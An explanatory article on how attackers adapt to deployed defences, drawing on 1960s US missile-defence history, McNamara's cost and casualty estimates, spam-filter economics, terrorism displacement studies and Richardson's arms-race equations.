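# How attackers adapt to a deployed defence: action and reaction from missile shields to content classifiers

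## What is an action-reaction cycle between defence and evasion?

In an action-reaction cycle, one side deploys something, or is expected to, and the other side responds with a counter-move, which prompts another in turn. When the first move is a defence, the response is usually a way to get past it. The phrase became common in American arguments about missile defence in the 1960s, but the pattern is not specific to missiles. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, and some users look for ways round the safeguards on AI models.

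The American Nike programme provides an example of one round of this cycle. In 1959 the US Army proposed to build Nike-Zeus, a system of radars and interceptors (missiles that destroy other missiles in flight), to protect the United States against Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). An ICBM is a rocket that climbs into space and releases a nuclear warhead, which falls on a target thousands of miles away. The Army wanted 120 batteries for $13 to $14 billion. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* of late 1966 explained why the plan had been a poor one. The Zeus missile was slow, so its crews would have had to fire while the warhead was still in space. With no air to slow it down, a light decoy travels through space just as a heavy warhead does, so the crews could not have told them apart. The radars turned mechanically and could follow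 few objects at once. The Soviet Union could therefore beat the system with decoys or with a large number of warheads arriving together.

So in 1961 and 1962 the Pentagon started on a different system, Nike-X. Its new interceptor, Sprint, could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds. With a missile that fast, the defenders could wait until the atmosphere had slowed the lighter decoys and separated them from the warheads. New radars steered their beams electronically and could track far more objects. But a Sprint battery covered a radius of only 25 miles, so an attacker could explode warheads on the ground outside that area and let the wind carry the fallout in. In the spring of 1965 the Pentagon therefore began work on another interceptor, Spartan, with a range of over 400 nautical miles.

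No Nike-Zeus battery ever guarded an American city. In this round, American engineers responded largely to Soviet moves they predicted. They worked out what kind of attack the Soviet Union could launch by the end of the decade and redesigned the shield against it. McNamara thought that if the Army had got its way in 1959, the country would have had to replace most of the system almost as soon as it worked.

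### Five ways past a defence

Evasion is any change that lets an attack succeed despite a defence. A countermeasure is the device or technique the attacker uses to do this. Engineers call a countermeasure a penetration aid when the missile carries it to confuse the defender's sensors. Examples include decoys and chaff (a cloud of metal strips that reflect radar). The main kinds of evasion all appear in McNamara's memorandum, from one side or the other.

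1. Disguise: the attacker makes the attack look like something else, or something else look like the attack. The decoys that Nike-Zeus could not have told from warheads are the standard case.
2. Manoeuvre: the attack takes a path that the defence cannot follow or reach. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a chain of missile sites across its north-western approaches, which the Americans called the Tallinn system. American analysts disagreed about its purpose, but if it was there to stop high-flying bombers, a B-52 could come in underneath it.
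3. Overload: the attacker sends more than the defence can handle. A typical Nike-Zeus battery was to have 50 missiles and to fire three at each incoming ICBM, so it would have run out after 16 targets.
4. Going round: the attacker uses a route, a target or a weapon that the defence does not cover. Fallout from outside the Sprint circle is one example. Bombers are another, and McNamara reckoned that the United States would have to spend a further $1.5 to $2.4 billion on air defence to stop the Soviet Union from undercutting Nike-X with them. A shift of this sort to another target, method or tool is called displacement.
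5. Attacking the defence: the attacker destroys or blinds the defence first. Radars are the obvious victims. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere also leaves a region that radar cannot see through, and an attacker could set one off for that purpose.

The kinds of evasion can overlap. Dummy warheads, for example, both disguise the real warheads and overload the defence. In September 1967 McNamara told an audience that an enemy could defeat any feasible missile defence by "simply sending more offensive warheads, or dummy warheads" than the defender could shoot at (Gwertzman, 1967, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*).

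Fixing one kind of weakness tends to leave another open, or even to widen it, so the kinds are still worth distinguishing. Sprint and the new radars dealt with simple decoys and large numbers of incoming objects, but left the attacker free to go around the defence. Spartan closed much of that gap, but it needed radars that could find small objects at very long range. These worked at relatively low frequencies, at which a nuclear explosion blinds a radar over a wider area. Raising the frequency helped but made the radar more expensive. The designers never ran out of weaknesses to fix, and McNamara did not expect them to. He predicted that new decoys, and new counters to them, would keep appearing, as they had in the contest between bombers and air defences.

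### Why a shield provokes anybody

A purely defensive system can alarm the other side because the two superpowers kept each other from attacking by threatening to retaliate. The *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967) defines the terms. A first-strike capability normally means the ability to attack first and eliminate the other country's means of retaliation. A second strike is the retaliation itself, by the surviving forces. Assured destruction is the reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. A country that has this ability, and whose opponents believe that it does, should not need to fight.

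McNamara estimated that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. A Soviet shield that stopped four out of five would let through about 440, enough to do that damage. A much better shield, or the same shield after a first strike had destroyed most of the American missiles, might not let through enough. A defence of cities thus reduces the damage the other side can do in a second strike, whatever its builders intend.

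The Soviet Union could make the same calculation about Nike-X, and McNamara assumed that it would. His memorandum contains a forecast for 1976. With no missile defence, a Soviet first strike would kill about 100 million Americans. A version of Nike-X costing about $10 billion, with fallout shelters and better air defence alongside it, would cut the figure to 15 million if the Soviet Union did nothing in reply. If it replied with 200 new mobile missiles, the figure would go back up to 90 million. These are projections by an official who was arguing against the system, and he noted himself that small changes in the pattern of attack would move them a good deal. But they show what he thought a reaction was worth to the attacker: it cancelled nearly all of the benefit. (Whether the attacker can afford it depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the attacker must spend to cancel a defence,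 divided by what the defence cost.)

### Reacting to a shield that does not exist yet

McNamara also stated the general principle in the San Francisco speech. He said that, whatever the two sides intend, "actions – or even realistically potential actions" in the build-up of offensive or defensive nuclear forces "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security policy research institute, quotes the passage in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

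If potential actions are enough to provoke a reaction, an opponent can react before a defence is deployed. Cycle time, the time from a defence's deployment to its evasion or from an evasion to its repair, runs to years for missiles, and each side can see the other's construction sites. If President Johnson had approved Nike-X in January 1967, the first parts would have gone into service in fiscal year 1971 and the last in 1974 or 1975. An opponent would have had ample notice and a reason to use it, because a country that began its reply only when the shield was finished might spend several years without a deterrent it could trust.

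The United States behaved this way. By late 1966 it had spent about $1.2 billion on penetration aids over five or six years, although it did not expect the Soviet missile defence around Moscow to start working before 1967 or early 1968. An earlier Pentagon planning memorandum, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, explains that development had to start early so that penetration aids would be ready, if needed, within the warning time that intelligence could give of a Soviet defence.

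Planners who work ahead of the evidence also tend to assume the worst. McNamara told his San Francisco audience that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case". In the forecast for 1976, his staff assumed the Soviet defence would be as good as Nike-X, although they believed the systems then being built were far inferior. They also expected the defence to spread. Years later, in *Long Road to Reykjavik*, McNamara called it a reasonable but perhaps incorrect assumption that the Soviet Union would extend the Moscow system across the whole country. It never did. An attacker may therefore react to a larger and better shield than the defender builds, and the defender still has to face that reaction.

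Albert Wohlstetter, a deterrence strategist, called the action-reaction idea a "portentous tautology" in 1974, and his criticism has some merit. If any potential action counts as a trigger, then every build-up has a trigger somewhere, and no record of events could contradict the claim. Harold Brown, who ran the Pentagon under President Carter, complained that the Soviet Union built up when the United States did and also when it slowed down, so it is too strong to say that actions "necessarily" trigger reactions. The claim becomes testable only when someone names the defence and the counter-move, dates each, and shows that the counter-move would not have happened without the defence.

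Despite this principle, McNamara announced in the same speech that the United States would build a "thin" $5 billion missile defence against China. He thought this safe because he did not expect it to upset the balance with Moscow, and because China was a different sort of opponent. Wilson (1967) pointed out in *$5 Billion 'Thin' Plan Approved* that the plan assumed China would for some time have too few missiles to exhaust the defence's interceptors, which is how the United States itself intended to defeat a Soviet shield. So an attacker may have good reason to react to a defence but lack the means to do it.

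### Not the same thing as an arms race

McNamara used the action-reaction idea to explain the arms race, and people often confuse the two. In the simplest kind of arms race, both sides build more of the same weapon, such as missiles, whereas in a cycle of defence and evasion they respond with different kinds of moves. Interceptors prompt decoys, and decoys prompt faster interceptors. Each move targets a particular weakness in the previous one, so it can make working equipment obsolete, as would have happened to Nike-Zeus.

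The American debate over the Moscow defence included both patterns. Many in Congress wanted to answer the Soviet shield with an American one, which is the arms-race response. McNamara preferred to answer it with missiles that could get through. The US Navy's new Poseidon missile was to carry penetration aids, and the Air Force's Minuteman III was to have three warheads, each aimed at its own target. Such warheads are known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), and whether missile defence led to their development is disputed. The two patterns overlap when an attacker tries to overload a shield by building more of the same missiles, since this both adds to the arms race and helps some missiles get through.

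The two sides need not agree that a cycle has begun. According to Gwertzman, McNamara explained his reasoning to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967, and Kosygin answered that his country saw nothing provocative in building a missile defence.

### Classifiers, monitors and their errors

In spam filtering and AI safeguards, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as messages to deliver and messages to block. A monitor watches behaviour over time, such as one account's activity over a week, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Either can produce misses, which are attacks it lets through, and false alarms, which are harmless things it treats as attacks. With a given classifier, the operator can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. For example, a stricter spam filter blocks more spam but also more legitimate messages,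 such as those from a bank.

Missile defenders make the same two errors as spam filters. They have a few minutes for discrimination, their term for telling a real warhead from decoys and debris. Mistaking a warhead for a decoy is a miss, and firing at a decoy is a false alarm that leaves one fewer interceptor for the real warhead. The errors differ in their consequences, since a missed spam message is a nuisance and a missed warhead may destroy a city.

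### The American programmes in order

The US Army began Nike-Zeus in fiscal year 1955, and the Pentagon turned to Nike-X in 1961 and 1962. In 1967 McNamara announced the thin defence against China. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited both to very small missile defences. In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against a large Soviet attack, with some of its weapons in space. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2002. In 2025 President Trump started Golden Dome, a plan for a shield over the whole country.

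## When does a defence make evasion worth paying for?

The United States paid for ways past the Moscow missile defence before that defence worked, because it thought it needed missiles that would get through. A spammer who runs into a good filter can stop, which the Pentagon did not think it could do. So an attacker's response to a defence depends on what the attacker would lose by quitting, as well as on how good the defence is.

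A requirement attacker, such as a state that wants to keep a nuclear deterrent, has to achieve a fixed result. A profit attacker attacks only while attacking is profitable. Some invented figures show how differently the two would reason.

### An attacker that has to get through

Suppose a state needs D warheads to arrive, and the defence stops a share q of whatever the state launches. The remaining share, 1 − q, gets through. If the state launches N warheads, it needs N(1 − q) to equal D, so

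N = D / (1 − q)

Say the state needs 100 warheads to arrive and has 100 missiles with one warhead each. With no defence, that is enough. If the defence stops 60% of the warheads, the state needs 100/0.4 = 250 missiles. The extra 150 missiles cost $4.5 billion at $30 million each.

Suppose the state could instead buy decoys and jammers for $1.5 billion, cutting the share of missiles stopped from 60% to 20%. It would then need 100/0.8 = 125 missiles to get 100 through. The 25 extra missiles cost $750 million, which brings the total to $2.25 billion. That is half the cost of adding missiles alone, so the state should pay for evasion.

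The state should not buy the package against a weaker defence. If the defence stopped only 30% of missiles, the state could restore its deterrent with 43 more missiles for about $1.3 billion, less than the cost of the package alone. The package becomes cheaper than adding missiles once the defence stops more than about 43%. Its advantage then keeps growing, because an attacker that relies on numbers has to double its force each time the defender halves the share of missiles that gets through. The state would need 500 missiles if the defence stopped 80% and 1,000 if it stopped 90%.

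A requirement attacker therefore never decides that a strong defence isn't worth evading. It may be unable to afford evasion, though, and McNamara's thin shield relied on China being in that position for some years.

The formula assumes that the defence stops the same share of warheads however many arrive, but a real defence can run out of interceptors. Suppose it can destroy only 60 warheads. To get 100 through, the state can launch 160, and the 60 extra missiles cost $1.8 billion. If decoys again cut the defence's kills by two-thirds, to 20, the state pays $1.5 billion for the decoy package and $600 million for 20 extra missiles, or $2.1 billion in all. Extra missiles alone are then cheaper than decoys. The attacker's choice between the two therefore depends on how the defence performs under a heavy attack, which its success rate against a light attack does not reliably predict.

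### An attacker that wants a profit

Suppose a spammer sends 10,000 messages at $1 each and gains $10 from each one that succeeds. (These figures are invented too.) If a share p succeeds, the profit is $100,000 × p − $10,000. The spammer can also spend $20,000 on disguising the messages, which raises the share that succeeds to p′ and makes the profit $100,000 × p′ − $30,000. If the spammer quits, the profit is $0.

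| Filter | Profit without evasion | Profit with evasion | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% succeed: $30,000 | 50% succeed: $20,000 | Carry on as before |
| Strong | 5% succeed: −$5,000 | 40% succeed: $10,000 | Evade |
| Robust | 5% succeed: −$5,000 | 20% succeed: −$10,000 | Quit |

The weak filter does too little harm to the spammer's business to justify spending $20,000 on a disguise. The strong filter makes undisguised spam unprofitable, so the disguise becomes worth buying. The robust filter makes disguised spam unprofitable too. As the defence improves, the spammer's spending on evasion therefore rises from nothing to $20,000 and then falls back to nothing, whereas the state's spending only rises.

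Evasion is better than carrying on here only if p′ exceeds p by more than 0.2, and better than quitting only if p′ exceeds 0.3. The strong filter and the robust one both stop 95% of ordinary spam, so an engineer who tested them on last month's messages would give them the same score. They differ only against a spammer who tries to evade them. A defender who works only on the attacks already coming in lowers p but leaves p′ unchanged, which widens the gap between them and gives the spammer more reason to evade.

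A defender does not have to rely on blocking alone. According to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), defensive measures make attacks either more expensive or less likely to succeed. The spammer who evades the strong filter makes a profit of $10,000, so any measure that adds more than that to the spammer's costs will end the business, even if it stops no further messages. Raising the price of each attempt above $2 or the price of the disguise above $30,000 would be enough.

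The size of the operation also matters, because a spammer who sends 100,000 messages still has to develop the disguise only once. Against the robust filter, this spammer takes in $200,000, spends $120,000 and keeps $80,000. The large operator therefore stays in business after the filter has driven out the small one, and a small operator may be able to return by buying the disguise from someone who has already developed it. A fall in the number of attackers doesn't mean that the best of them have left.

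### Moving to another target

Suppose the spammer has a second possible target, a text-message service with no filter, where spam would make $15,000. Against the weak email filter, the spammer keeps sending emails and makes $30,000. Against the strong filter, disguised emails would make only $10,000, so the spammer switches to texts. The email provider sees spam collapse with no sign of evasion and may well conclude that the filter has solved the problem, even though people are now getting spam by text.

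Economists who study terrorism have thought a good deal about this kind of displacement, because a government that guards one building leaves others unguarded. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist Walter Enders explains that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as firms do, so when one kind of attack requires more resources, they switch to similar kinds.

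Displacement can also cross borders. In 2000 there were 426 transnational terrorist attacks (those involving more than one country), according to State Department figures reproduced in Sandler (2003), *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*. Of these, 200 hit American interests, but none took place on American soil. Sandler concluded that the United States had deflected attacks abroad without making its people and property safe. He also described a "deterrence race", in which several countries face the same terrorists and each spends more on its defences to push the attack onto somebody else, so that together they spend too much. The figures for 2000 cannot prove that defences caused the pattern, since Americans abroad may always have been easier to reach.

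A stronger defence does not always send attackers to another target. Enders and Sandler (2005), in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, point out that terrorists weigh a target's value as well as how hard it is to hit. If they value it enough, they will attack it despite its fortifications, which may even add to its value. Enders and Sandler used quarterly data from 1968 to 2003 to test whether attacks moved after rich countries tightened their security following September 11, 2001. They found no general shift from rich countries to poor ones, partly because rich countries had few attacks in 2001 to displace. The exception was attacks that killed or injured Americans, which did shift to poorer countries. They also found a shift in attacks to the Middle East and Asia.

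### The case of airport metal detectors

After a wave of hijackings, American airports began to screen all passengers in early 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. William Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (1978), reported that the authorities caught 15% of hijackers in 1968, 60% in 1972, and all of them from 1973 to 1976. There were 11 hijackings in those last four years. Landes estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more without screening and with the chance of arrest still at its 1972 level. He projected this range from data that ended in 1972, at the end of the peak years, so it assumes that the wave would not have subsided on its own.

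Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tried to find out what would-be hijackers did instead. They used quarterly counts of different kinds of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988 to evaluate six antiterrorism policies. Their method, vector autoregression with intervention analysis, predicts the number of attacks of each kind from the recent numbers of every kind. It adds a term that switches on when a policy begins, to capture any change that earlier attacks do not explain. Modelling all the kinds together makes it possible to detect one rising as another falls.

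After the metal detectors came in, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but there were more kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages). After the United States fortified its embassies, there were fewer barricade missions and more assassinations in the long run. By contrast, the Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

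In 2006, Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley made a rough estimate of the effect of airport security by pooling five studies. According to a summary by CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates ways of preventing crime, airport security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The effect on all attacks combined was not statistically significant.

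The evidence is too weak to show that each hijacking prevented led to one new attack. Four of the five studies used data from the same period, 1968 to 1988, so they are not five independent tests, and something else in the early 1970s may have encouraged kidnappers. Some attacks also kill far more people than others, so the harm could grow even if the number of attacks stayed the same or fell. NSF, the American science-funding agency, reports Sandler's conclusion that attackers who switched from protected facilities to people may have caused fewer incidents but greater human harm.

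Later researchers went back to the hijackings with different data. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, start from a rule much like the spammer's. A crime is more likely when

p × benefits > (1 − p) × costs

where p is the offender's own estimate of the chance of success. Here the costs fall only on those who fail, which suits hijackers better than spammers, since a hijacker's main expense is prison or death. The researchers assembled 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003, with fuller details for 828 of them from before 1986, and studied what affected the time until the next attempt. Metal detectors and police at the checkpoints made new attempts less likely. So did a change in Cuba, a favourite destination: once Cuba made hijacking a crime, fewer hijackers tried to go there.

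When Dugan and colleagues separated the hijackers by motive, however, they found that the policies had significantly reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists. This is hard to reconcile with simple displacement. If most of those who gave up wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, they are unlikely to have turned to assassinating diplomats. It seems more likely that the hijackers who resembled profit-driven attackers quit, while those with a cause did not. The lack of a significant result does not rule out an effect on terrorists, and Enders and Sandler did find a fall in hijackings in data on terrorists alone.

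Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, addressed the question more directly by following only terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. They looked at whether these groups changed their methods, targets or weapons. Some kinds of attack showed displacement, while others showed what criminologists call a diffusion of benefits, in which a defence also reduces attacks it was not meant to stop. Displacement is therefore possible but far from certain, and a defender has to ask what else the particular attacker could do and how much they would gain from it.

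### When the rounds grow and when they die out

An attacker's evasion may prompt the defender to repair the defence, which may prompt more evasion. Whether this goes on for ever depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose the attacker answers each unit of the defender's effort with r units, and the defender answers each unit of the attacker's effort with s units. The defender's effort in each round is then rs times its effort in the round before. Effort shrinks from round to round if rs is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1.

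If r = 0.8 and s = 1.1 (also invented values) and the defender starts by spending $100 million, the attacker replies with $80 million, the defender with $88 million, the attacker with $70.4 million, and so on. Each round is 0.88 times the size of the last. After ten rounds the defender's new spending is down to about $28 million, and if the rounds went on indefinitely, its total spending would approach $833 million. The cycle fades even though the defender always spends 10% more than the attacker just spent, because the attacker always replies with 20% less than the defender just spent, which more than offsets the increase.

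Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the causes of war, worked out a continuous version of this in the 1930s. He had ordinary arms races in mind, but x can just as well stand for a defender's effort and y for an attacker's:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which x and y change. The constants k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other. The constants α and β measure how strongly expense and weariness slow each side's buildup, an effect that increases with the side's own effort. The constants g and h represent grievances, Richardson's term for whatever makes a side arm regardless of what the other does.

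The defender would settle where dx/dt is zero, which gives x = (k/α)y + g/α. Each extra unit of the attacker's effort therefore eventually raises the defender's by k/α, and each extra unit of the defender's effort raises the attacker's by l/β. These two ratios correspond to s and r. Richardson's condition for stability is that αβ is greater than kl, or equivalently that rs is less than 1. If the condition holds, the two sides approach a steady level, which need not be zero because g and h keep some spending going even when neither side is reacting to anything new. If kl is greater than αβ, a small increase on either side sets off growth without limit, at least until something outside the equations stops it.

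### Planning for the worst case

In the example above, each round of new spending is 0.88 times the one before, so the cycle fades. If the attacker is unsure how good the defence will become and prepares for one that would call for 1.5 times the response, r rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and rs from 0.88 to 1.32. The rounds then grow, and after ten of them the defender's new spending is about $1.6 billion instead of $28 million. Any increase in the response above about 14% would have made the rounds grow.

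Missile planners tend to assume the worst about what the other side will build, and the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists, attributes this to how long weapons take to build. A major weapon takes a decade or more to develop and deploy, and its designers hope it will stay useful for at least another decade, so they have to guess what the other side will have 20 years or more ahead. Nobody can do that accurately, and planners would rather be overprepared than underprepared. According to the study, their worst-case assumptions speed up the cycle between offence and defence.

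A state that regards its deterrent as a matter of survival will usually prefer overestimating a defence to underestimating it. If the state with 100 missiles prepares for a defence that stops 60% and the real one stops 40%, it has wasted about $2.5 billion on 83 missiles it did not need. If it prepares for 40% and the real defence stops 60%, only 67 of its warheads arrive and it has lost its deterrent.

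Fairly small errors in estimating a defence also lead to large errors in sizing the reply. If the attacker responds by adding missiles, a defence that stops 60% calls for 150 extra, and one that stops 69% calls for about 223, nearly 1.5 times as many. Overestimating the defence by nine percentage points is therefore enough to multiply r by about 1.5. The required reply grows less steeply if the attacker uses evasion instead, but a planner may be just as pessimistic about whether the decoys will work.

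Long lead times therefore affect whether a cycle grows as well as how fast it runs. A spammer can send some messages today and see which arrive, but a missile builder may have to forecast the enemy's defence 20 years ahead and cannot test a missile against it before a war. The arithmetic shows that a small overestimate would have been enough to make the cycle grow, but only the historical record can show how much American and Soviet planners actually overestimated each other's defences.

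The attacker's early start is a particular problem for a defence against nuclear missiles. One warhead on a city is a catastrophe. The American Physical Society points out that such a defence therefore protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race immediately.

### What the models leave out

The least realistic assumption in Richardson's equations is that their constants stay fixed. The spammer's r is zero against a weak filter, positive against a strong one and zero again against a robust one, so a growing cycle can end suddenly when the attacker quits. A state's r falls when it runs out of money. Either side may also run out of ideas, or find one that the other can't afford to counter. The test rs > 1 also doesn't show who is winning, because a dollar spent on decoys may cancel much more or much less than a dollar of spending on interceptors.

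Some of the spending is not a reaction to the other side. The American Physical Society attributes part of the waste in American missile defence to programmes that began with a president's enthusiasm or a heated political argument, before anyone had properly examined the designs. Richardson's equations can account for such spending only through g or h, and if those are free to change, the equations will fit almost any history and are hard to refute. Albert Wohlstetter's complaint about tautology applies here too. The equations also leave out agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972, which neither side's reaction coefficient would have predicted.

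In both attacker models, the attacker knows how well the defence works. Real attackers have to find out by trying, and a defender can make that harder by keeping the defence secret or changing it often. A defender can also choose a filter with the likely evasion in mind, which turns the problem into a game where each side has to predict what the other will do.

A defence also usually faces more than one attacker, and attackers learn from each other. Dugan and colleagues describe a 1986 study in which Robert Holden estimated how many further attempts each hijacking in the United States inspired between 1968 and 1972. On average, each successful hijacking for transport led to 0.75 further attempts, and each successful hijacking for ransom led to two. Unsuccessful hijackings led to no detectable imitation. At those rates, ransom hijackings would multiply if more than half of them succeeded and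 die out if fewer did. A defence that pushes the success rate below half therefore prevents many more attacks than it stops directly. A defence that lets a few spectacular evasions through may lose much of this benefit.

Many attackers fit neither model. A terrorist group may care a great deal about one target and hardly at all about another, and some of its members may be willing to die. The US Federal Aviation Administration counts a hijacking as successful only if the hijackers reach their destination and nobody kills or arrests them on landing. The hijackings of September 11, 2001 were failures by that definition. A defender judging whether an attack is still worthwhile has to use the attacker's idea of success, and may not know what that is.

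## Who pays more in each round, the attacker or the defender?

Attackers and defenders can counter each other for decades without either side gaining anything. Who comes out ahead depends on how much each must spend to undo the other's last move. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount the attacker must spend to cancel a defence, divided by what the defence cost. A ratio below 1 favours the attacker, and a ratio above 1 favours the defender. If a $10 billion shield takes $5 billion to cancel, the ratio is 0.5, and an attacker with the same budget as the defender can keep going for longer.

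A defender deciding whether to extend a shield needs the marginal cost ratio, which compares the cost of the next piece of defence with the attacker's cost of offsetting that piece alone. This ratio excludes money already spent, so it can differ considerably from the ratio for the whole shield. Much of the early money goes on radars and computers, which stop nothing by themselves. The first interceptors are therefore expensive when those costs are included, and later ones may be cheap.

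### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior arms control adviser, made the marginal ratio a condition for deploying missile defences. He announced it in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, nearly two years into the Strategic Defense Initiative. Soviet officials were then arguing that the programme would force them to build more ICBMs. Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, recorded their argument a week after the announcement in a private note, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces.

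The Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted two criteria from Nitze's speech. A defence had to be survivable, meaning able to withstand attack, because otherwise it would be a tempting target for a first strike. It also had to be cheap enough to extend that the other side would have no incentive to add to its offence. Arms Control Wonk (2010) also lists feasibility as a criterion. Survivability affects the cost test too, because an attacker who can blind a shield by destroying a few radars can defeat it cheaply, whatever the interceptors cost.

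According to the Los Angeles Times, critics of the programme had welcomed these standards because they promised an almost mathematical verdict. The cost estimates differed too much to provide one. One Soviet source estimated that effective countermeasures would cost 1 to 2% as much as the shield. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, a paper in favour of the programme, dismissed this estimate as extreme. It argued that the cost-exchange ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose missile defence, because costs change with technology and doctrine. Costs do change, but new technology can also make attacks cheaper.

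Nitze's test also assumes that an attacker who has to spend more than the defender will give up. A requirement attacker may spend more and carry on. McNamara's staff had analysed such a case almost twenty years earlier.

### Two shields and the Soviet reply

In his draft memorandum of late 1966, McNamara priced two versions of Nike-X. Both covered the continental United States with 1,200 long-range Spartan interceptors. One added 1,100 short-range Sprint interceptors around the 25 largest cities, for a total investment of $9.9 billion. The other put 7,300 Sprints around 50 cities, for $19.4 billion. His staff then estimated how many Americans would die in a nuclear war in 1976, by which time even the larger version could be in place.

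| Millions of American deaths | No shield | 25-city shield | 50-city shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet first strike, no Soviet reaction to the shield | 100 | 15 | 10 |
| Soviet first strike, after a reaction | – | 90 | 75 |
| Soviet retaliation, no reaction to the shield | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Soviet retaliation, after a reaction | – | 75 | 70 |

The reaction consists of 200 new mobile missiles against the 25-city shield and 650 against the 50-city shield.

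Soviet planners would have cared most about retaliation, because their deterrent depended on it. The 25-city shield would have cut the deaths from Soviet retaliation from 80 million to 15 million. Adding 200 mobile missiles would have brought them back to 75 million, which for Moscow would have nearly cancelled the shield's effect.

The Soviet reaction would not have cancelled all of the shield's benefit to the United States. In a Soviet first strike, the 25-city shield would still have saved 10 million American lives, and the 50-city shield 25 million. McNamara nevertheless concluded that the damage "would not be reduced in any meaningful sense". Someone who thought 75 million deaths meaningfully better than 100 million could have accepted all his figures and still wanted the shield.

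The same figures show how far the marginal ratio can differ from the average. The first $9.9 billion of defence would have drawn a reaction of 200 missiles. Another $9.5 billion, to extend the shield from 25 cities to 50, would have drawn 450 more. The extension would therefore have burdened the Soviet Union more than twice as much per dollar as the basic shield, which made it easier to justify by Nitze's standard. This is largely because the extra interceptors cost only about $1.5 million each with their radars, against $4.3 million each in the 25-city shield.

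### The price depends on what the attacker needs

How much the Soviet Union would have had to spend depended on how many American deaths its leaders thought were needed to deter an American attack. McNamara did not claim to know, so he gave a range.

| American deaths that Soviet leaders think will deter | Soviet spending needed per $1 of American spending |
|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 |
| 33 million | $0.50 |
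| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $1.25 |
| 66 million | $1.67 |

The same kind of shield could therefore be a terrible bargain for the United States or a fairly good one, even if neither side's technology changed. Much of the spread in the ratios probably comes from the damage the shield would have let through anyway. If Soviet retaliation could still kill 15 million Americans despite the 25-city shield, Soviet leaders who were satisfied with 22 million had to make up only 7 million, while leaders who wanted 66 million had to make up 51 million, about seven times as many. The ratios in the table rise by nearly the same factor.

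McNamara himself thought adequate retaliation required a great deal of destruction. The example he gave in San Francisco the following year would have killed over a third of the Soviet population. Sixty-six million people were about 30% of the American population in the mid-1970s. If Soviet leaders had applied McNamara's standard, they would have been at the bottom of his table or off the end of it. The attacker would then have paid more than the defender, spending at least $1.67 for each American dollar.

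He considered it virtually certain that the Soviet Union would act to keep its deterrent, and he believed it had the technology and money to do so. His argument against the shield therefore depends much more on the Soviet Union being a requirement attacker than on how cheaply it could respond. That is also why he expected both countries to spend more without becoming any safer.

Defenders don't always stop spending when the cost ratio is against them. For more than a decade, the Soviet Union spent substantially more than the United States on air defence against bombers. The US Strategic Air Command estimated throughout that time that about 85% of its bombers would get through, and McNamara thought most of the Soviet money was wasted.

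He warned that past experience suggested the Nike-X shields would cost 50 to 100% more than he had estimated. If they had cost twice as much and the Soviet missiles had cost what he expected, every ratio in the table would have halved. Even the bottom row would then have favoured the attacker, at $0.83 to the defender's dollar. The Soviet missiles might have gone over budget too. He also expected cities outside the shield, such as Tampa and Sacramento, to complain that their taxes were protecting New York and Washington. He thought that once the United States started building, the bill would reach about $40 billion over ten years.

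The estimates of deaths assumed that the interceptors would work very well. At the time, Spartan was still being designed, and Sprint had fully succeeded in only one of its first six tests. If the shield worked badly, the attacker could offset it at lower cost. McNamara also warned that small changes in the forces or the pattern of attack would alter the results considerably, so the difference between $1.00 and $1.25 doesn't mean much. The nearly sevenfold difference between the top and bottom rows is harder to attribute to such changes.

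### Cheaper problems: China and the missile silos

McNamara was more favourable to a lighter version of Nike-X, with 480 Spartans and 455 Sprints, which would cost about $4 billion plus $200 million a year. He estimated that it would reduce American deaths from 5 million to none in a Chinese first strike with 25 missiles, and from 10 million to 1 million in one with 75.

Against a Soviet first strike in 1974, the same equipment would have reduced American deaths from 100 million to 85 million, and McNamara thought the Soviet Union could offset even that with a limited and cheap reaction. The cost-exchange ratio therefore depends on who the opponents are, not just on the interceptor.

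McNamara did not expect China to have a significant number of ICBMs before the mid-1970s. He thought "relatively modest additional outlays" would probably keep the damage low well beyond 1985, even as the Chinese force grew. He was in effect claiming that the marginal ratio would keep favouring the United States as China built more missiles, but he gave no figures. The claim may have held only while the Chinese force was small and crude.

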